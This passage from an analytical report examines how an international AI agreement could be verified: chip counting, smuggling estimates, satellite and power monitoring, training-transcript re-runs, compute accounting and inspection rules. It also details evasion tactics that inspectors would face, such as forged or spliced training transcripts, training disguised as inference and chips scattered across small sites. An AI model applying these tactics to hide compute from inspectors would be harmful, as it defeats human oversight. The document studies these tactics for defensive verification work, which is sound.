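It also assumes that inspectors will recognise a false entry, and a US criminal case shows how they could fail to. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges over servers worth billions of dollars that were allegedly diverted to China. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had left. Cameras allegedly filmed a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, and another person using a hair dryer to move serial-number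 labels onto the dummies. Prosecutors say the dummies later fooled a US Department of Commerce audit as well. In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

If a check recognises a false entry only with probability p, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pf)^n. If inspectors miss half the dummies they examine, they need 598 checks instead of 299. If they read only the labels and the dummies carry genuine ones, p is zero and no number of checks will find a dummy.

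Inspectors therefore have to test the machine. They could switch it on and time a calculation that a dummy could not perform. Some chips, including the H100, also contain a private key, a secret number that the chip can use to sign a message proving its identity. The key stays in the chip even if someone moves the label to another one. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep their keys secret from a well-funded government with physical access to them.

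### Factory output and sales records

The supply count is easier to check than for most goods because few companies make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need.

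A hypothetical factory processes 2,800 silicon wafers, each with 60 chips, and reports that two-thirds of the chips work, which gives 112,000 working chips. If the true share is 71 per cent, the factory has made about 119,000 and can divert 7,000 without changing its wafer count. But if each chip needs six units of memory, the extra chips need another 42,000 units, which will appear in another company's sales. Inspectors could compare those sales with the declared number of chips. They made a similar comparison with Iraq's calutron workshops.

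Epoch AI already tries this kind of check from outside. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes how it compares the estimated total supply of wafers, packaging and memory with the amounts that the main designers' chips would have needed. It could not assign about 38 per cent of the memory supply in the last quarter of 2024 to any of the four designers it tracks. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US export controls, but the remainder also includes unused capacity, other designers' chips and errors in the model, so it can't serve as a count of hidden chips.

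Sales records show where the chips went next. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold another 1.1 million, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. However, knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries.

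Import records and an equipment count already disagree for one company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* attributes that figure to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia staff catalogued equipment at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The gap of about 50,000 is 37 per cent of the imports, too large for ordinary counting errors to explain.

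But the gap does not show where the processors are. Some may have been in transit or storage, since one shipment had arrived only the month before. US and Singaporean officials have been examining whether Megaspeed supplied China, while Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

If a company imports a chip into Malaysia and secretly sends it on to China, Malaysia's balance will be one chip short, but China's will still close because no record of legal supply to China includes the chip. Inspectors would need to examine declarations from several countries together, and chips could still be smuggled through a country outside the agreement. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through university purchases and shipments via South-East Asia.

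Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raises this to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by their likely sales and adds chips that bypass dealers, which gives about 700,000. The combined central estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

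The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released an estimate for 2024, and the publication ChinaTalk later extended it to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

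ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the rough agreement between these figures supports them less than agreement between independent estimates would. The largest uncertainty in Epoch AI's first method is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes this share is 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

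### Remote location checks

Inspectors could avoid many visits if they could verify a chip's location remotely. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers around the world send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels more than 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of the server. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

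The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another device near the server can then sign the replies while the real chip works elsewhere. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that designing and testing sufficiently secure new chips would take at least two years. A faster option is to seal a small secure processor in a tamper-proof case with an existing chip. Technicians would need physical access to every chip, so this would help only with chips inspectors had already found.

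### Power, cooling and satellite images

A large data centre is hard to hide from above. Epoch AI distinguishes one from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then estimates the site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a figure in the building's permit.

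The method doesn't always work so well. Epoch AI first estimated the power of one Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because it had misidentified the type of cooling. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 100,000 chips of a known type, that means a range of roughly 70,000 to 140,000. Images could therefore confirm that the data centre exists but would not reveal another 7,000 chips inside.

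A separate building for the 7,000 chips might also escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 7,000 would draw about 7. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts. They base this on a single study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

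The limit comes largely from the cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit on about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1-megawatt one fits in a 12-metre shipping container. A government could therefore divide the 7,000 chips among seven ordinary-looking buildings.

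Electricity records, too, are better for finding large data centres than small ones. A large data centre stands out because it draws a lot of power steadily, day and night. Smaller ones are harder to identify because there are many more of them, and some factories and cold stores have equally steady demand. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a government could block.

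Public searches have located a growing share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered about 15 per cent in November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 per cent, across 86 sites, by September 2026. On 3 December it was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Most of the rest is probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and says that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing from its database. It also relies on permits, news reports and company announcements, mostly from the United States, and a government hiding a data centre would not publish these. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government actively concealing its sites could hide 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, though 100,000 would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and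 colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to other checks, and points out that a government could hide scattered chips instead of a data centre.

### Old chips and domestic factories

Inspectors can check a chip's history most reliably if they have followed it since manufacture. When an agreement takes effect, millions of chips will already be in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system that had tracked them. Inspectors will therefore take the opening stock from the government's first declaration. If the government leaves out 7,000 chips it bought three years earlier, and inspectors count only new supply from that date, the accounts will balance every year despite the omission.

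Inspectors can extend the supply count to earlier years, as they did with South Africa's enrichment records, but less information is available for those years. Epoch AI's sales estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and they do not subtract retired chips. Manufacturers' own records may go back further, though they will not show every resale.

Chip production is growing so fast that Epoch AI expects the last two years' sales to make up most of the world's stock, even if no chip ever wore out. Hidden old chips would therefore soon be a small share of the total. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so those chips could also become more useful.

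A government that controls its own chip maker can cause a more lasting problem because, unlike Iraq, it could alter its supplier's order books. China has a domestic supplier in Huawei, whose Ascend chips Epoch AI includes in its sales estimates. A government that could direct such a company might reduce the reported wafers, working chips and sales by the same fraction, so that the three sets of records would still agree. The same risk applied to North Korea's reactor logs.

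Foreign suppliers would still have some independent evidence, such as their sales of memory and manufacturing equipment. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. But a factory can make extra chips with memory it stockpiled before the agreement, so no new foreign sale would reveal them. If the country also makes its own memory, inspectors couldn't rely on foreign memory sales at all and would have to count wafers inside the factory.

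## AI compute: checking what declared chips were used for

Inspectors who had found and counted every chip would still not know what the chips had been used for. Running a reactor changes the isotopes in its fuel whether or not anyone keeps a log, so inspectors could compare plutonium samples with North Korea's declared history and find that they did not match. A chip keeps no comparable record, because each job overwrites what the last one left in memory. Heavy use wears a chip, but the wear doesn't show whether the chip trained a language model or simulated the weather. Most evidence of past computation therefore exists only if someone records it while the work is going on, and the operator keeping the record may want to hide what the chips did.

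A record like this is useful if an honest operator can make it with little extra work and a dishonest one can't easily fake it. The best candidate is the series of states a model passes through during training, where each state is the set of numbers, called weights, that make up the model at that point. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the computer processes a batch of data, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly. Another computer can repeat the arithmetic that produces each state from the one before, so an operator who invents the states has to make them fit that arithmetic.

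### The training transcript

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that governments use this to verify limits on AI training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then worked on the central test. They built on a 2021 method that let a developer prove ownership of a model by showing how it was trained. Later versions differ in detail, but the procedure is roughly this:

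1. The operator declares the training code, settings and data, and publishes a hash of each. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one.
2. Random numbers that the operator cannot choose determine the starting weights and the order of the data.
3. During training, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and of the training algorithm's internal state, and publishes its hash.
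4. Once the hashes are public, the verifier picks segments of the run at random. The operator hands over the checkpoints at both ends of each segment, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
5. The verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the declared data and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

The verifier has to choose the segments after the operator publishes the hashes. Otherwise the operator could compute only the segments the verifier was going to check.

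*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific models, compares the end points with a ratio:

error = distance between the re-run and declared end weights / distance the weights moved during the segment

The ratio is small if the operator computed the segment as declared, because the two results then differ only by rounding. A segment that the operator never computed, or computed with other data, does not reproduce. To limit storage, the operator commits to the checkpoints after each pass through the data, keeps the segments that the verifier draws and deletes the rest.

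As with random checks on chips, 299 re-runs are enough if 1 per cent of the segments are false. For a run with 10,000 segments, that means repeating about 3 per cent of the computation. Splitting the run into 100,000 shorter segments reduces this to 0.3 per cent, but the operator has to save ten times as many checkpoints.

*Verde* (2025) describes a different search, for two parties who have both run the entire training job and got different results. They compare N checkpoints to find the first mismatch, re-run only the segment before it with N finer checkpoints, and continue until they reach a single step. The search repeats 1/N + 1/N² + …, or 1/(N − 1), of the training, which is about 1 per cent if N is 100. It could settle a dispute over a run, but only after someone had repeated the whole run.

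A transcript covers only the work the operator declares. Shavit proposed that software built into the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, so that inspectors could find omissions. An inspector would later retrieve the snapshots and ask the operator which training run each came from. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden one. If a tenth of the chips were working on a secret model, snapshots from 30 randomly chosen chips would have a 96 per cent chance of including it, provided the operator had not tampered with the software or disguised the weights.

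### How a false transcript could pass

An operator who has trained a prohibited model could try to pass it off as the product of harmless data. He could invent a series of checkpoints between random weights and the finished model, then look for data that would push each checkpoint towards the next. Researchers have forged training transcripts for small models. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues would make the operator commit to the order of the data in advance. If that order is random, he can't arrange the data to produce the steps he needs.

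This defence doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, because there is no finished dataset to put in order. Baker and colleagues suggest instead checking how the operator generated the data, which is a much less definite test.

An operator could also join parts of two real training runs. Every segment would then reproduce except the one containing the join. In a run with 10,000 segments, 299 random re-runs would find that segment only 3 per cent of the time. The verifier can instead check all the segments with tests that need little compute. It can look for a sudden jump in the weights, or check that each checkpoint does unusually well on the data it has just seen, since models partly memorise recent examples.

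The training code itself could be dishonest. It might pretend to learn from the data while really copying finished weights that the operator had hidden there. Baker and colleagues propose making the code fit the standard form

W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

where W is the weights, g is the gradient at each step and u is a simple update rule. The verifier can then calculate the gradients with separate code and see whether they agree.

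Each of these defences addresses a known attack. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have been limited and that new attacks may be found. A transcript is therefore weaker evidence than an isotope ratio, because no government can change how uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, while a clever programmer might find an easier way to produce a convincing transcript.

### Re-running work despite rounding errors

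Re-running a declared computation often gives a slightly different result even when the declaration is true, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that these differences can build up over a training run until the final weights differ. Re-running short segments from saved checkpoints gives the differences less time to build up.

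The problem also affects inference, which is using a finished model to answer requests. Inspectors have to check inference too, or an operator could hide a training run by declaring that the chips were serving customers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, with random choice switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts.

The method Karvonen and colleagues propose allows for the noise. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, usually using random numbers to pick it. If the verifier knows the seed that generated those numbers, it can repeat the choice. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match, and most of the others have only two or three plausible alternatives. The researchers tested whether they could catch an operator who had secretly compressed a model's weights to 4 bits each, which would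 free computing power for something else. With 300 tokens, they could distinguish compressed from honest output almost perfectly. A small change to the sampling settings was harder to detect when the operator and verifier used different chips, because their outputs then differed more even when the operator was honest.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, goes further and treats the rounding errors as evidence. Cankaya found that inference on Nvidia chips gave results identical to the last bit when the model, chip type, software and way of dividing up the work stayed the same, except in a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test, it predicted 71 million intermediate values of a model without error.

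Rounding errors are therefore computing's closest equivalent to an isotopic signature. They depend on the hardware and software that produced them, and an operator would struggle to fake them without doing the calculation. But they survive only in saved results, so someone has to record the output or a hash of values from late in the calculation.

The errors can also reveal some hidden work. Chips usually process several requests together in a batch. Adding undeclared requests to a batch changes its size, which can change the rounding of the declared requests. This method is not reliable, though, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave the same results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software removes the effect on purpose, so an agreement might have to forbid that software.

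Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 random requests would give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreported one in a thousand. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, this would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Three server processors could do that in a day, but also imitating the rounding would require at least 30. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating an AI chip multiplies the work by about 10,000, which would mean about 30,000 processors for the same check. The two estimates may describe different tasks, since Cankaya imitates only the arithmetic and not the entire chip.

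None of this yet allows training to be re-run exactly. Cankaya tested only inference, and some common training software adds gradients in an unpredictable order. Some leading developers already use deterministic alternatives, but *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training through its gradients, describes exact replay as difficult in systems optimised for speed. Verifiers therefore have to accept small differences, and an operator could try to hide changes within that tolerance, much as someone diverting plutonium hides the theft within measurement error.

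### Compute accounting

Even if every declared job is genuine, the chips may have done other work as well. Compute accounting tests this by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. In an invented example, an operator has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second. In 60 days they could perform at most

10,000 × 10^15 × 60 × 86,400 = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The operator declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at 19 per cent of their maximum. If 40 per cent is normal for such a run, the chips should have performed 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That leaves about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, enough for a second run of the same size.

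The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as normal.

| Normal utilisation | Expected work, FLOP | Unexplained, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.0 × 10^25 | almost none |
| 30 per cent | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| 40 per cent | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill. An honest operator might have had broken chips, slow networks, abandoned experiments or weeks of waiting for data. Many chips also repeat calculations during training because this is quicker than fetching stored results. Scher and Thiergart describe a case where chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run declared as 10^25. Repetition on that scale would explain almost half the gap in the example if the 40 per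 cent counted every operation. If it counted only useful operations, as developers' published figures often do, that figure already allows for repetition, and the operator can't use repetition to explain the gap.

Setting the benchmark too low, on the other hand, could let an operator hide spare computing time. Suppose inspectors assume 40 per cent, but the operator has secretly reached 50. He declares a run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which seems to use up all 60 days. In fact he finished it in 48, leaving 12 days for another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could assume 50 per cent for everyone, but then less skilled operators would look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest helping those operators improve their efficiency, which would mean giving technical help to a rival.

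An operator might also pad the declaration with work that the chips never had to do. He could list the same job twice, include pointless calculations in the code, or use a small model to predict a large model's answers and report them as the large model's. Checking for duplicates and asking for intermediate results would help detect this padding. Baker and colleagues think pointless calculations would be the hardest kind to detect.

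Idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones, so if power meters show high power draw for all 60 days, the operator can't explain the gap by saying the chips were idle. Converting power into a number of operations is harder, because the relationship changes with the type of calculation, the temperature and the amount of data moving through memory.

Several researchers are trying to identify AI workloads from electrical signals. The test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) catches most long training runs within a day, even when someone is trying to defeat it. Missed detections would matter less for a 60-day run than for a short one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers a case closer to a false declaration, using measurements of electrical current from chips that were supposedly serving users but had training hidden among the requests.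 Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that an operator might disguise training as inference by making it about 20 per cent slower, a slowdown a government could easily accept. They suggested letting inspectors read the code briefly while recording the power pattern of approved jobs, then investigating only if the pattern changed.

### Six layers of verification

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues combined these ideas into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. They listed what each layer still lacks but did not estimate its strength as a percentage.

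| Layer | What it observes | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code and data inside the chip | Features on some AI chips that check software and protect data | Versions that a government could not break |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Possible connection points between servers | Suitable taps, and software to compare the traffic with declared jobs |
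| Physical sensors | Power, temperature and similar signals | Electricity meters | Reliable ways to convert readings into work done |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff report | Programmes in other industries | Proof that they would work against a determined government |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff | Long use in arms inspections | A reliable way to detect rehearsed lies |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Intelligence agencies | Evidence that other governments can check |

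The technical layers differ in how directly they measure the computation. A secure chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. With a network tap, inspectors have to infer this from traffic, and a tap between individual chips could fill a one-terabyte disk in about a second. Sensors provide the least information, so inspectors have to combine their readings with re-running the computation.

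The layers that rely on people are the most ready to use, and their strength depends on how many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. They also warn that AI could take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

The taps and the sensors both need "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that the operator and the verifier jointly secure and use to analyse sensitive data. A hidden flaw in those clusters could defeat both layers at once, although Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent.

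They list research problems but set no dates. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated development times for several similar mechanisms. They thought operators could start keeping registries of training transcripts in less than a year, but that re-running parts of declared jobs would take one to five years to develop. They gave two to five years for secure processors that monitor AI chips, though one version fitted beside existing chips might take less than two. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimated that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort.

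Some parts may be ready sooner. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes everything that goes in or out, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The tap would make it harder to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, but the work could still take place inside the data centre.

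### What a finished model can reveal

Even if inspectors have only the finished model, with no checkpoints or sensor readings, they can sometimes find evidence that contradicts its declared history. If an operator says that the training data ended in 2024, but the model describes obscure events from 2025 without access to a search engine, the declaration is almost certainly wrong. Reproducing a long, rare document that is missing from the declared data is similarly strong evidence of a false declaration.

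The reverse test is much weaker. Models memorise only part of their training data, so a model that can't reproduce a document may still have trained on it. An operator could also train the model further to make it refuse to reproduce the document.

The weights give less information about the amount of computation. Training a standard model takes about six operations per weight for each token of data. A model with 170 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

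6 × 1.7 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Inspectors can count a model's weights, but they can't count its training tokens the same way. If an operator declares 10 trillion tokens but uses 20 trillion, the computation doubles and the model stays the same size. The model should perform somewhat better, and researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict performance from model size and the amount of training data. Inspectors would have reason to question a declaration if the model performed far better than the declared training could explain. But cleaner data or a better algorithm could have the same effect, and Baker and colleagues caution that these formulas are imprecise and may hold only for certain kinds of training.

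Developers can also build in evidence in advance, for example by marking data so that a model trained on it behaves in a recognisable way. According to OVIG's review, such methods alone do not establish that someone followed the declared training process. A mark can show that a model was trained on the marked data, but the operator can still leave the rest of the training data out of the declaration. A government that secretly trained a prohibited model would also have no reason to give that model to inspectors.

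### Secrecy, cost and scattered work

Re-running requires access to what companies and governments most want to protect. Scher and Thiergart consider a future where governments need such agreements, and compare the secrecy of advanced model weights and code to that of the location of nuclear weapons. The usual proposal is to do the re-run on a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and secures the computers, the operator controls everything that leaves the room, and the only output is whether the declaration passed, which is too little information to reveal a model. Each side must still be sure that the other has not tampered with the equipment, and Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the unfinished tasks.

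Cryptography can prove that a calculation is correct without revealing it, but for now this takes far too long. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs about 44 minutes to prove that a small model produced a single token correctly, and an estimate that another system would need 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

Baker and colleagues calculate that storing users' requests for a month would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing them. Hardware could cost much more. Existing chips might prove too insecure for the first layer, since researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable security technologies from Intel and AMD. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues would avoid this by putting the monitoring in separate devices that technicians can add to existing chips, though this might mean making and installing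 millions of devices.

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can also make up for immature technology by granting more access. In one of their proposals, which needs no access to code, technicians would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones outside it. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them with cameras. A pod could still answer text requests, because text needs little bandwidth. But to train one large model together in the usual way, the pods would have to exchange gradients. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, every exchange would involve 200 gigabytes and take more than two days over a link of one megabyte per second. A single pod of the chips in the earlier example, running at 40 per cent, would need about six years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

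Progress in distributed training could undermine the proposal by letting distant groups of chips work together while exchanging less data. It also makes exempting small data centres from inspection riskier, and Scher and Thiergart think that even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips might need monitoring.

Small errors at many sites can also add up. Suppose a country declares 20 data centres with 10,000 chips each, and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the work at every one. No single site's gap is suspicious, but together the gaps equal the output of 10,000 chips. Inspectors would need to set their limit on unexplained work for the whole country and compare transcripts across sites, because a government could divide one secret training run among all 20.

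## Access, records and dispute rules for a compute regime

Inspectors can count chips and re-run training only if an agreement lets them into the building and obliges the operator to keep records. Koopmanschap and Barten list the verification provisions in eight proposed AI agreements. Seven provide for on-site inspectors, and seven for a register of chip locations. Six allow challenge inspections, which can go to undeclared sites. Five protect whistleblowers, and four provide for interviews or human intelligence. The nuclear cases give reasons to include all of these provisions and suggest how to word them.

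### Baseline dates and records

A government could get rid of chips without witnesses while it negotiates an agreement, as Iraq did with equipment in 1991. If the baseline is the day the agreement takes effect, chips that disappear the week before may never appear in a balance. With an earlier baseline, each government would list the chips it held on, say, the first day of the year before talks began, and account for any it had since sold, moved or scrapped. An earlier date covers more chips, but fewer records survive to check the list against.

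The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives governments 120 days to register their chips and requires an updated register every 90 days after that. Its commentary considers staged deadlines, with 10 days for data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. Staged deadlines would let inspectors start with the sites that are easiest to find, but they would also give governments longer to hide the small ones.

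*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that even a false register is useful, because the government has to tell a more detailed lie and may contradict itself. Baker's example is Syria, which said it had bought barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor.

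An agreement should therefore require operators to keep original purchase orders, shipping papers, job logs and meter readings, not just summaries. They should have to keep them for longer than the five years required of South Africa, because inspectors there needed older records. Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive user data for perhaps only days, to protect privacy. Operators could preserve records and still protect privacy by keeping job logs and hashes for the life of the agreement and deleting users' data early. Inspectors would then have to check their samples before the deletion date, because nobody can recreate a deleted file from its hash.

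### Samples, custody and interviews

The dispute over North Korea's fuel rods showed that inspectors need to choose their own samples. A compute agreement should let them pick which machines, log entries and training segments to check, after the operator has submitted a final list. Inspectors must also be able to trust their instruments. Baker reports that in US–Soviet missile inspections, the host supplied some of the equipment and the inspectors could test it against calibration standards.

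Custody is harder to arrange for data than for dust samples. IAEA inspectors sent their swipes to several laboratories abroad, but the draft treaty forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. Companies would probably insist on this, since one disk could hold a valuable model. But if the evidence stays in the country, inspectors lose access to it when the government expels them, as North Korea did twice. One compromise would be to store an encrypted copy in a third country and split the key between the government and the agency, so that neither could read it alone. The agreement would then have to treat a government's refusal to release its half of the key as a breach.

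Inspectors also need to talk to the engineers who ran the machines. In the PNNL interviews, Hooper remembers an Iraqi spokesman on centrifuges who began to sweat whenever he gave the official account. To let inspectors bypass such spokesmen, a compute agreement could require each operator to name the engineers responsible for a cluster and make them available for interviews within days.

The presence of government officials at interviews is a harder problem. The draft treaty allows an engineer's home government to oversee the interview and prevent misconduct, which would also let it intimidate the engineer. Holding interviews abroad may not help. Baute never supported doing so for Iraqi scientists in 2002, because their families would have stayed in Iraq. Baker and colleagues would limit interviewers to a narrow, agreed scope, which protects trade secrets but also helps staff rehearse their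 answers.

Whistleblowers need protection from the same governments. The draft treaty voids contracts that would stop staff from reporting violations, offers them and their families asylum, and makes retaliation a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees visit the verifier for the same length of time, so that an employer cannot tell who talked. Financial rewards might attract false allegations, so they would consider paying only for independently confirmed ones.

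### Tips and undeclared sites

A compute agreement should explicitly permit inspectors to use third-party information, a practice North Korea disputed in 1993. It should allow such information to justify a question or a visit, but not a finding of breach, because other governments can't check the source and the information may be forged, as the Niger letters were.

The agency also has to protect its sources. In Iraq, governments briefed the director general and the head of the inspection team, who passed details only to the inspectors who needed them. The draft treaty requires its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives. Read literally, this requirement would send a tip about a secret Chinese data centre to Beijing, which conflicts with the draft's promise to protect whistleblowers' identities.

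Under the draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect it. Until it does, foreign officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, similar to the 10 to 28 inspections that US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties allowed. If a government had hidden chips in 7 of 200 plausible buildings, 20 random inspections would have only a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors would need tips, electricity records or satellite images to shorten the list.

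### From the first question to a finding

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that routine IAEA inspections follow a programme and do not depend on anomalies. An AI agreement would also have to define what triggers closer scrutiny and how the response escalates. North Korea's safeguards agreement required it and the IAEA to consult "forthwith" but did not specify a number of days. The IAEA Board found North Korea non-compliant almost nine months after the first inconsistencies.

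Hidden chips would keep running throughout such a dispute. At the rate assumed earlier, 7,000 of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four days. The draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Five days is still too long to prevent a first violation. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need more than a year to reach it, so the agreement could allow longer deadlines.

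An honest government might need weeks to trace thousands of chips, so the following procedure requires a quick first answer and allows more time for evidence. The procedure and the case are both invented.

| Day | Step | What happens | Chips unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency asks about a set of purchases and orders the government to preserve records and leave machines in place | Suppliers' records list 7,000 chips that the register omits | 7,000 |
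| 7 | First written answer | The government says the manufacturer took back 1,500 faulty chips, and the manufacturer confirms it | 5,500 |
| 30 | Deadline for corrections | It registers 2,000 chips from a university store, where inspectors test them, and says a dealer shredded the other 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 40 | The agency checks the answers | The dealer's weighbridge records account for only 500 | 3,000 |
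| 42 | Challenge inspection | Inspectors find 2,900 of the listed chips in a former printing works | 100 |
| 60 | The government comments on all the evidence | It says the building belongs to the military | 100 |
| 75 | Vote | The governing board finds a breach | 100 |

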